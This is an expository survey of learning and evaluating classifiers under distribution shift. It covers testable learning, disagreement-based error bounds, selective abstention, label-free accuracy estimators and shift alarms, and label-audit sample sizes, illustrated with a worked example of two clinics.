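Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target or accepts it and outputs a predictor. Two conditions must each hold with high probability, say 99%:

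- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the predictor's target error is at most ψ(λ) + ε.
- *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Here ε is a tolerance that the user chooses, λ is the joint error, and ψ is a fixed function, such as a multiple of λ. In the simplest case, some rule in the model class makes no errors in either domain, so λ = 0 and soundness limits the target error to ε. Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

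The definition assumes nothing about the target inputs, although it allows the learner to rely on a known distribution of source inputs. With unlimited computing time, the learner could measure the input distance, d, and accept if d is small. But all known algorithms for computing d take exponential time, even for simple model classes, so Klivans and colleagues look for faster tests.

One of these tests is for *halfspaces* through the origin. With two features, such a rule is a straight line through the origin, with label 1 on one side and label 0 on the other. The source inputs form a round, bell-shaped cloud around the origin, and a single line separates the labels perfectly in both domains. The learner takes three steps:

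1. Fit a line to the source labels, using enough data to ensure that the true line is very close to it.
2. Consider every line that is equally close to the fitted one.
3. Count the target inputs about which any of these lines disagree. Reject if they make up more than three quarters of ε, and otherwise output the fitted line.

If the source data determine the line's direction to within 1 degree, the candidate lines disagree only in a narrow double wedge, which contains about 1.1% of the source inputs. The true line is one of the candidates, so the fitted line can be wrong only inside the wedge. With ε at 5%, the learner accepts if at most 3.75% of the target inputs lie in the wedge, which leaves 1.25 points for sampling error. If the inputs haven't changed, about 1.1% of the target inputs lie there and the learner accepts.

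This test can accept a target that is very different from the source. Suppose all the target inputs form a tight cluster far from the wedge, and two lines 3.6 degrees apart enclose it. Those two lines give different labels to every target input but to only 2% of the source inputs, so d is at least 0.98 and a bound based on d would be useless. The test still accepts, because all the candidate lines give the cluster the same label.

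The test can fail if the line doesn't have to pass through the origin. The true line may be so far out that nearly all the source cases have the same label, and then little can be learned from them about the line's direction. In that situation, Klivans and colleagues predict the common label for every target input and check the target's *moments*, which are the averages of the features and of their products. If these closely match the source's, few target inputs can lie far out in any direction, so few can be beyond the line.

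For some model classes, every test needs a very large number of cases. One example is the class of *monotone* rules, in which an extra symptom can never change the prediction from sick to healthy. If patients are described by k yes-or-no answers, certifying such a rule to within 10% takes at least 2^(0.04k) cases from one of the two domains once k is large enough. With 1,000 answers, that would be about 1.1 trillion cases. The number of cases needed to learn the same rules without a shift grows much more slowly with k.

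*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to neural networks that predict numbers, such as blood pressure. Its soundness condition limits the target error to the lowest source error in the class plus λ plus ε, with errors measured as root mean squares. The test constructs new features from both domains' inputs and accepts only if no weighted combination of them is typically much larger in the target than in the source. The difference between two networks' predictions is approximately such a combination, so if the test accepts, networks that nearly agree in the source also nearly agree in the target.

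For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the source inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For deeper networks, the running time rises steeply as ε shrinks. The algorithm makes no assumption about the target inputs, but it needs a limit on how extreme the target labels can be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary, since a few enormous labels can dominate the squared error and a sample may miss them.

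### What does acceptance certify?

If λ is not zero, soundness means that the target error is at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove this for the general moment test with a constant of 32, so the limit is below 100% only if λ is less than about 3%. Nobody can check whether λ is that small without target labels.

The extreme case is a target with the same inputs as the source but with every label flipped. At such a clinic, 60% of patients would test positive, as at the first clinic, but only 25% of them would be sick, compared with 87.5% of those who test negative. Because the input distribution is unchanged, completeness requires the learner to accept. Any rule is right at one clinic exactly as often as it is wrong at the other, so its two errors add up to 1, and λ = 1. "Positive means sick" is wrong about 20% of patients at the first clinic and 80% at this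 one. The learner's guarantee is only that the error is at most 100%, or some multiple of that.

A better learner could not avoid this. Suppose a learner guaranteed a target error of at most 0.9λ + ε, with ε = 1%, and some rule in the class fits the source labels perfectly. If nothing has changed in the target domain, λ = 0, so the learner must output a rule that is wrong at most 1% of the time. If every label has flipped, the learner receives the same data and outputs the same rule, which is now wrong at least 99% of the time. The guarantee then fails, because λ = 1 and it allows an error of at most 91%.

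Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived and say that any meaningful learning should be hopeless in it. Like many in the field, they assume that a small λ is realistic. That may often be true, but it is an assumption about target labels, and passing the test is not evidence for it.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows more exactly what a learner can certify. The usual guarantee adds the lowest source error in the class to λ and ε, which is wasteful. If the second clinic were identical to the first, λ would be 0.40 and the lowest source error 0.20, so the guarantee would allow an error of 60% for a rule that is wrong 20% of the time. Stavropoulos removes the extra term by using a quantity that anyone can calculate without target labels. For a predictor h, it is the largest value that any rule f in the class gives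 for

(share of target inputs on which h and f disagree) − (source error of f)

This equals the largest amount by which h's target error could exceed λ, whatever the target labels are. For the marker rule at the second clinic it is 0.20, because the opposite rule disagrees with it about everyone and has a source error of 0.80. The marker rule's error there is therefore at most λ + 0.20, whereas Ben-David's theorem gives a bound of λ + 0.44.

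In Stavropoulos's version, the learner accepts only if this quantity is at most ε. Acceptance certifies that the change in inputs can't raise the error more than ε above λ, but λ itself may be large if the meaning of the labels has changed.

### A critic in place of the missing labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about the target labels, which lets them calculate an actual number. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the share of target inputs on which the two disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they do. If the critic's predictions were the true labels, this would be exactly the rise in the model's error. The bound is:

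target error ≤ source error + disagreement discrepancy + sampling margin

For example, suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs. The limit is 10% + (35% − 2%) = 43%, plus the margin. With 10,000 cases from each domain and 99% confidence, the margin is 3.4 points. Some target samples in the paper's experiments had only 68 images, which makes the margin at least 18 points.

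The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption that the model's disagreement discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than its disagreement discrepancy with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because they choose the critic to make the model look as bad as possible, while nobody chooses the true labels that way. The critic must be simple, however, so they use a linear rule based on either the network's internal features or its *logits*, the final scores it gives each class.

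The only possible critics for the marker rule are the four rules based on the marker. The worst is "everyone is sick", which disagrees with the marker rule on about 64% of the second clinic's patients and 40% of the first's. The discrepancy is therefore 0.24, and the error bound is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44, or 44%. The bound would hold under covariate shift, where the marker rule's actual error would be 17%, and under label shift, where it would be 28%. If every label were flipped relative to the stable hypothesis, the error would be 83% and the bound would fail. In this example, the method gives the same number as Ben-David's theorem without its λ term.

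Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. Its advantage is that people can judge when it is likely to be true. They tested it on 11 collections of images, including photographs of objects, satellite pictures and medical images, with several ways of training the model. They report separately on domain-adversarial methods such as DANN:

| Critic's inputs | Bound held, other training | Average gap | Bound held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
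|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Logits | 98.9% | 15 points | 75% | 9 points |
| Logits, without the sampling margin | 75.6% | 8 points | 41.7% | 6 points |

The gap is the difference between the limit and the true error. With logits and ordinary training, a model that was wrong 20% of the time might typically get a limit of about 35%. A limit this loose could still be enough to show that a model is usable. Four methods that estimate accuracy directly were closer on average, but they overestimated it for at least 70% of these shifts.

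Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the bound's failures on models trained with domain-adversarial methods. These methods train the network to make the source and target domains hard to tell apart. A critic that agrees with the model in the source and disagrees in the target could be used to tell them apart, so such a critic is hard to find. The critic's discrepancy is then small even if the model's error is large. When the logit bound failed for these models, it overestimated accuracy by about 5 points on average.

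A critic can also be too simple. When Rosenfeld and Garg gave it only a few combinations of the internal features, the error limits became lower and eventually wrong. Such critics also learned more slowly, so slow learning gives some warning that a critic is too simple, even without target labels. It doesn't show whether the labels have changed.

If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, no critic can disagree with the model more often in the target than in the source. The limit on target error is therefore no higher than the source error plus the sampling margin, however much the labels have changed. Rosenfeld and Garg consider a complete reversal of the labels unlikely and note that models in practice never have exactly 0% accuracy. However, their evidence comes entirely from images, where changes in P(y|x) are rarer than in hospital records or income data.

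Target labels can confirm the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target images and no domain-adversarial training, the labels made it virtually certain that the assumption held in 56% of cases with internal features and 26% with logits. In the other cases, the labels neither confirmed nor refuted it.

### Abstaining on individual cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a learner that can refuse individual inputs. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on everything else. With high probability, the following must hold:

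share of source inputs refused + share of target inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε

Refusals are limited in the source rather than the target because the learner should refuse most inputs when the target consists mostly of unfamiliar ones. The limit still protects familiar inputs. If the learner refuses at most ε of the source, then the refused inputs that are at most twice as common in the target as in the source make up at most 2ε of the target.

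Their algorithm, Rejectron, also works by looking for disagreement. It fits a rule h that makes no errors on the source data, then searches the model class for another rule that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target sample. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two rules disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

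The algorithm relies on the assumption that the true labelling rule belongs to the class and is the same in both domains, so the true rule agrees with h on every source case. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the target sample, the search would have continued. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses disagreement to raise the error bound for the whole domain, whereas Rejectron uses it to decide which cases to refuse.

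Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. The source had only lower-case letters. Half of the first target was capitals, and half of the second was thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that the classifier had got wrong. The method trained a model to distinguish source from target images and refused those that looked most like target images. It achieved low error on both targets while refusing few source images. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without using target images, had an error rate of 0.8% on the first target and 77% on the second, where a copied letter may look normal by itself even though thousands of copies together are suspicious.

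The guarantee is much weaker when labels are noisy. If the best rule is wrong up to 0.5% of the time in each domain, no learner can guarantee that its refusal rate in the source and its error rate in the target are both below 2.5%. Refusing to predict can also be unfair if the learner does it more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues say it is sometimes better to collect more varied training data, or not to use machine learning at all.

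Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm for refusing whole domains can be converted into an efficient one for refusing individual inputs, and vice versa, if nothing is known about the source distribution and the true rule is the same in both domains. To convert a learner that refuses whole domains, they first run it on the full data. If it rejects, it must have detected a difference between source and target, which they use to divide the inputs into regions. They repeat this within each region, then abstain in regions that contain almost only target inputs.

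Both tasks are therefore probably intractable without assumptions about the source distribution, even for halfspaces, which is why the fast tests require such assumptions. Completeness is also a modest requirement, because it lets a learner reject any shift, however harmless. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a *tolerant* version that must also accept small shifts.

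Abstaining doesn't help the second clinic. Both test results are common at both clinics, so refusing to diagnose positive patients would mean refusing 60% of the first clinic's patients as well. A familiar result may mean something different in a new place, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that it doesn't. In their example, a detector for illegal images can abstain on unfamiliar pictures, but if the law changes, the correct labels may change too.

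The revised criteria for gestational diabetes are a real example of such a change. For a model that reproduces the old criteria perfectly, the revision raises the error from 0 to 5.3% while the glucose readings stay the same. Ignoring sampling error, the three approaches give these results:

| Approach | Guarantee after the revision | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the whole domain | Accepts, with an error of at most λ + ε | Yes, but λ is 5.3%, which the hospital can't know without new diagnoses |
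| Train a critic | Error of at most 0% | No, the error is 5.3% |
| Abstain on individual cases | Answers for nearly everyone, with errors on at most ε of them | Not if ε is below about 5% |

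## How well do label-free accuracy estimates and alarms work?

The second clinic may settle for an estimate without a guarantee. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a model's target accuracy from unlabelled data. They judge these methods by testing them on datasets for which they already have target labels, using those labels only to score the results. Other methods only raise an alarm when a model seems to be failing.

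### Four estimates from the same ten cases

Most classifiers give every possible class a probability, and the highest of these is the model's *confidence* in its answer. Suppose a model has classified ten labelled source cases and ten unlabelled target cases, and eight of its source answers were right:

| | Confidence in each case | Average | Cases below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.89, 0.84, 0.76, 0.64, 0.55 | 0.85 | 2 |
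| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.53 | 0.76 | 4 |

*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the mean target confidence, 76%. *Difference of confidences* starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence, giving 80% − (85% − 76%) = 71%. *Disagreement* uses a second copy of the model, trained on the same data with different random choices, and estimates the error as the share of target cases on which the two copies differ. If they differ on three of the ten, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

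Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which consists of two equations:

share of source cases with confidence below t = source error

estimated target error = share of target cases with confidence below t

The first equation determines the threshold, t. The model got two source cases wrong, so two source cases must fall below t. Any value between 0.64 and 0.76 meets this condition, such as 0.70. Four of the ten target cases fall below 0.70, so the estimated error is 40% and the estimated accuracy is 60%. The equation only matches totals, so the two source cases below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong.

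The four estimates range from 60% to 76%, and none of them would change if someone flipped every target label.

The marker rule shows what some of these methods assume. A positive result is right 75% of the time at the first clinic and a negative one 87.5%, so these are the natural confidences to use. Their average at the second clinic is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%, which is the covariate-shift answer. Difference of confidences also gives 83%, because the rule's average confidence at the first clinic equals its accuracy there. Two copies trained on the first clinic's table would learn the same rule and never disagree, so the disagreement method would estimate 100% accuracy. ATC needs a threshold that puts the share of first-clinic patients below it equal to the rule's 20% error there, but that share can only be 0%, 60% or 100%.

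A model's average confidence correctly estimates its accuracy under covariate shift if its confidence equals its true chance of being right. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so engineers *calibrate* them by rescaling their outputs until confidence matches accuracy on source data. Garg and colleagues point out that a network calibrated on source data rarely stays calibrated in a new domain.

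### The 2022 comparison

When they introduced ATC in 2022, Garg and colleagues compared it with the other methods on collections of images and text. Some of the results, after calibration on source data, were as follows. Each number is the mean gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
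| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews by other people | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, novel subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its natural shifts include new photographs of the same kinds of object. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet's objects into broad classes. In its novel version, the target data contains kinds of object missing from training, as if a model had learned "chair" from armchairs and was then tested on rocking chairs.

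ATC had the smallest error in all four rows, but its error was more than twenty times as large in the last row as in the first. A gap of 18 points could make a model that is 62% accurate look 80% accurate. The ranking of the other methods also varied. Disagreement did about as well as average confidence on the images but far worse on the Amazon reviews.

### When ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues also analysed an artificial problem in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly. In a version with concrete numbers, the label is 1 when a measurement is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the measurement's size is spread evenly between 1 and 9. A second feature, the shortcut, is either +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of source cases. The classifier adds the measurement to five times the shortcut and predicts 1 if the total is positive, with more confidence the further the total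 is from zero.

When the shortcut matches the label, the total is between 6 and 14 on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is always right. When the shortcut conflicts with the label, the total ranges from 4 on the wrong side to 4 on the correct side, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Its source error is therefore 5%. The ATC threshold is at an absolute total of 2, because half of the conflicting cases and none of the matching cases fall within 2 of zero.

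If the shortcut conflicts with the label in 60% of target cases, the true error rises to 30%, and ATC also estimates 30%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate is correct however often the shortcut matches the label in the target. But ATC doesn't identify which cases are errors. Half of the conflicting cases below the threshold are correct, and half of the errors are above it, so the two mistakes cancel in the overall estimate.

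They stop cancelling if the target measurements are smaller. If those measurements only reach 6, the total in a conflicting case runs from 4 on the wrong side to 1 on the right side. The classifier is then wrong in 80% of these cases, but only 60% of them are within 2 of zero. With conflicts in 60% of target cases, the true error is 48% and ATC's estimate is 36%, so it overestimates accuracy by 12 points. Covariate shift and overlap both hold here, because the label still depends on the measurement as before and every target input could also occur in the source. Reweighting the source data would therefore find the true error, given enough cases. ATC fails because it depends on a different assumption, about how confidence relates to error.

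### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Another family of methods compares many models. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes an evaluation of more than 100,000 models under 60 shifts in images and text. Plotting each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy often gives points close to a straight line, regardless of architecture, training method or amount of training data. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. With the line, one could predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

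Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute that needs no labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, and compared each pair's agreement in the source with its agreement in the target. Whenever accuracy lay on a line, so did agreement, and the two lines nearly coincided. This suggests a procedure:

1. Train several networks on the source data.
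2. Measure how often each pair agrees in the source and in the target.
3. Fit a line to these results and check that they lie close to it.
4. Use the line to convert each network's source accuracy into an estimated target accuracy.

Before fitting the line, Baek and colleagues convert percentages to the *probit scale*, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For a collection of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A source accuracy of 60% is 0.253 on the probit scale, so the line predicts a target accuracy of 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.120, or about 55%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives about 53%.

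The table compares the two lines for four shifts. R² is the share of the variation that a line explains:

| Target | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
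| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The mean error of the estimates was at most 2 points where agreement lay on a line. Agreement did not lie on a line for the wildlife and tissue images, but this could be detected without labels. That warning is an advantage over ATC. The method is limited to neural networks, since the agreement of other models, such as random forests, follows a different line from their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later adapted it to large pre-trained models.

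Accuracy may not follow the agreement line, even when that line fits well. Two networks that both rely on grass to recognise cows will agree about a cow on a beach, and both will be wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that agreement systematically overestimates accuracy when models rely on misleading correlations like this one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither accuracy nor agreement stays on a line under every kind of shift. Flipping all the labels in a two-class target would make a rising accuracy line slope downwards but leave the agreement line unchanged.

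### What later tests found

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. It scored how well each estimator ranked the models by accuracy, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation, and counted scores above 0.7 as effective. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Nine of the ten estimators worked on small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, the kind of test earlier papers had used most often. Results on natural shifts were much more mixed.

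On two medical datasets, the models ranked higher by agreement tended to be less accurate. The correlation between the agreement ranking and true accuracy was −0.64 for the cancer tissue dataset and −0.53 for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

CheXpert was one of three datasets whose target was a single subgroup that models often get wrong, and at most one of the ten methods was effective on any of them. In another, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Most blond people in the source are women, and the target consists of blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that models confidently classify these men as not blond, which would mislead any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy. The failures disappeared when they tested one category of image at a time, which gave subgroups without a strong misleading correlation.

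The second clinic also wants more than a ranking. An estimator that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models perfectly. That ranking could help a hospital choose among several models, but it wouldn't show whether the best one was good enough to use.

Rare classes also make accuracy harder to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, studied image classifiers, including one for skin lesions, that were trained mostly on a few common classes. Across 197 shifts, the mean error of the accuracy estimates was 7.3 points for calibrated average confidence, 10.4 for difference of confidences and 4.4 for ATC. Such classifiers tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, so Li and colleagues calibrated each predicted class separately.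 The best version of their method reduced the mean error to 2.9 points. But when a target contained only the two rarest classes, the mean error was 27.0 points with ordinary calibration and 21.7 with separate calibration. Sensitivity was harder to estimate than accuracy, with mean errors of 20.4 and 15.0 points.

Newer estimators have reduced the worst errors. *ALSA* (2025) reports errors below 10 points on every dataset it tested, while each competing method exceeded 10 points on at least one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods rely only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose outputs become less reliable under shift, so it adds evidence from a separate pre-trained model. The second model could reveal an error that several copies of the first share, but both models could be wrong if a hospital changed its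 definition of a disease.

### Alarms that go off too easily

Raising an alarm is easier than estimating accuracy, because it only requires separating acceptable from unacceptable performance. The simplest alarms test whether the inputs have changed at all. With enough data, such a test can detect changes that make no practical difference. If the share of positive tests at a clinic rose from 60% to 60.2%, in two samples of a million patients each, a standard statistical test would show a highly significant difference. Under covariate shift, however, the rise would lower the marker rule's accuracy by only 0.025 percentage points.

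*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to the business.

Solozobov's experiment used 1.37 million loans from an 11-year period. Four monitors tracked a credit model's inputs, its scores and two measures of its certainty. Loans from later years differed so much from those in the reference period that the combined alarm level was already at its maximum before Solozobov made any artificial changes. The individual measures still responded when he altered the inputs. When he altered only the relation between inputs and outcomes, none of the four changed in any period, which was inevitable because none of them uses the outcomes.

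### An alarm for harmful change

A more useful alarm would not go off when inputs change harmlessly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposed one called CALD, which monitors *prior-fitted networks*. Developers train these networks in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled cases, such a network can then predict the labels of new cases without further training.

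CALD tests how easily the network can be made to contradict itself:

1. Set aside some labelled source cases as an *anchor*.
2. Draw a batch of 128 other source cases and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Adjust the network's final layers in 50 small steps, so that it predicts the anchor's true labels but contradicts its recorded predictions for the batch.
4. Record the *anchor loss*, which measures how badly the adjusted network predicts the anchor labels. Then undo the adjustments.
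5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are results for 50 source batches.
6. Do the same with a batch from the target, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is in the lowest 5% of the source results.

A low anchor loss is the bad sign. If a batch resembles the anchor, changing the network's predictions for the batch also disturbs its predictions for the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can reverse its predictions for the batch and still keep the anchor loss low, so the source labels give little support to its original predictions for the batch. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses a similar idea.

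If the inputs haven't changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee requires fixed settings. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) for each dataset using batches they knew had shifted, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. With a fixed learning rate, the method detected shifts about as well on average.

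They tested CALD on 14 datasets with two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points in seven of the datasets, which they counted as harmful shifts, and by less or not at all in the other seven. Averaging their results over each group gives:

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
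| Model's confidence alone | 95% | 45% |
| Distance between source and target inputs | 94% | 17% |

CALD's main advantage is fewer false alarms. On an income-prediction dataset where accuracy was 9.4 points higher in the target domain, CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other monitors did so every time. But its performance varied greatly between datasets. It almost always raised an alarm for a harmless shift in bank-marketing data, and with TabPFN it detected the harmful shift in cancer-tissue images only 19% of the time.

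Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that raises an alarm only if the model's confidence has fallen as well. In a separate test with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, the share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. However, an overconfident model could suppress a justified alarm.

CALD comes with a theorem that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently extreme shift than under no shift. Nguyen and colleagues checked the theorem's main condition on ten benchmarks and report that none met it. They then found by direct measurement that, on nine of the ten, contradicting a batch interfered more with the anchor when the batch came from the source. The evidence that CALD works on realistic shifts is therefore experimental, and the theorem at most explains why it might work.

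### Changing the labels on purpose

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a close version of the flipped-label thought experiment. They swapped the meanings of the classes in the target data of ten datasets and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. They measured detection as the probability that a shifted batch looks more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is guessing. On nine of the ten datasets, this probability stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. For bird photographs, it was 0.56 both before and after the swap, although accuracy fell by 98 points.

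The exception was a forest cover dataset, where detection rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The researchers' sampling of the target batches had also slightly changed the mix of inputs, and CALD responded to that change.

They also ran the opposite experiment, changing how common each class was but not what its members looked like. Accuracy barely changed, yet detection reached at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. So CALD can react strongly to a change that hardly affects accuracy and miss one that greatly reduces it.

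### What does a good record justify?

Garg and colleagues proved that every label-free estimator must fail on some shifts, yet several of these methods do well on most benchmarks. Both can be true because the proof covers all possible shifts, and a benchmark contains only a few dozen selected ones. In image collections, the meaning of the labels seldom changes much. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and blur tends to reduce a network's confidence along with its accuracy. Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why nine of their ten methods worked on a collection in which mainly the backgrounds change. P(x) had probably changed far more than P(y|x) there.

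The choice of benchmarks also matters. If researchers develop estimators mostly on artificially damaged photographs, they will keep the methods that suit such photographs. Miller suspects that the straight-line relation itself is closely tied to properties of the benchmark datasets.

A good record is therefore evidence about targets that differ from their sources as the benchmarks do. A hospital that replaces a scanner but keeps its diagnostic criteria and patients might reasonably expect a well-tested estimator to be accurate to within several points. If it has also started to see a rare form of the disease, a better guide is the novel subpopulations in Nonliving-26, where the best method was off by 18 points on average. The hospital can't tell from the record which comparison is appropriate. Leest and colleagues note that performance estimators commonly assume that P(y|x) is unchanged.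 Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose a score that correlates strongly with target accuracy on image benchmarks, and accept that the assumptions behind domain adaptation may be impossible to verify without target labels.

The same applies to alarms. Suppose half of the input shifts that a hospital meets are harmful, and that CALD with TabICL raises an alarm for 95% of the harmful shifts and 43% of the harmless ones, as it did on the 14 datasets. After an alarm, the probability that the shift is harmful rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.43) = 69%. If there is no alarm, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.57) = 8%. But if the inputs stay the same, an alarm is equally likely whether or not the disease has been redefined, so the absence of an alarm doesn't change the probability that it has.

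The success of average confidence on thousands of photographs would also give the second clinic no reason to prefer the accuracy of 83% implied by covariate shift to the 72% implied by label shift.

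## How much do a few target labels add?

The second clinic can diagnose some of its own patients to find out whether its marker rule is right 83% or 72% of the time. A diagnosis helps because it is usually more likely under one hypothesis about the shift than under another, whereas the clinic's test results are equally likely under both. The number of diagnoses the clinic needs depends on what it is willing to assume.

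### An audit that assumes nothing about the shift

Suppose the clinic picks n patients at random, diagnoses them and counts how often the rule is right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share differs from the true accuracy by t or more:

P(difference ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. With t at 5 points:

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8

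A random sample of 738 diagnoses from the target is enough to estimate the rule's accuracy to within five points with 95% confidence, whatever the shift, the model or the number of features. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of one point takes 18,445. These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for every possible accuracy. If the rule is right about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 246 for the five-point margin. Large failures can be detected with far fewer diagnoses. Twenty give a margin of 30 points, which is enough to tell an accuracy of 83% from the 17% that flipped labels would produce.

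Estimating the correlation takes more labels than estimating the accuracy. Of 738 random patients, about 266 test positive, and their labels are enough to estimate P(disease | positive) only to within about 8 percentage points.

### Six diagnoses

Suppose the clinic is sure that either covariate shift or label shift holds. Reweighting the first clinic's table gave a 75% chance of disease after a positive test under covariate shift, and 25% under label shift. Each positive patient who turns out to be sick therefore triples the odds in favour of covariate shift, and each healthy one triples the odds in favour of label shift. If covariate shift is true, the average evidence per diagnosis, measured in natural logarithms (*nats*), is

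0.75 × ln 3 − 0.25 × ln 3 = 0.55

If label shift is true, each diagnosis also provides 0.55 nats of evidence on average. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 = 3.00 nats, or about six diagnoses on average (3.00 / 0.55 = 5.5). Each diagnosis changes the odds by a factor of three, so the clinic would stop at 27 to 1, when it has diagnosed three more of one kind of patient than the other. This takes 5.6 diagnoses on average and gives the wrong answer one time in 28.

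Negative patients are less informative because the two assumptions give them similar chances of disease, 12.5% and 1.6%. If the clinic diagnosed patients at random instead of choosing positive ones, it would need to diagnose ten to twelve patients.

### When neither assumption is true

The six diagnoses can badly mislead the clinic if some other hypothesis is true. If every label were the opposite of what the stable hypothesis predicts, 25% of positive patients would be sick, the same as under label shift. The clinic would conclude that label shift holds and that its rule is right 72% of the time, when the true figure is 17%. The two cases differ only among the negative patients, 87.5% of whom would be sick if the labels were flipped, and the clinic hasn't examined any of them.

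Or suppose the clinics differ in how many patients smoke, so that 47% of positive patients are sick. The clinic would still reach odds of 27 to 1, after about nine diagnoses on average. It would always choose wrongly, picking label shift 58% of the time and covariate shift the other 42%.

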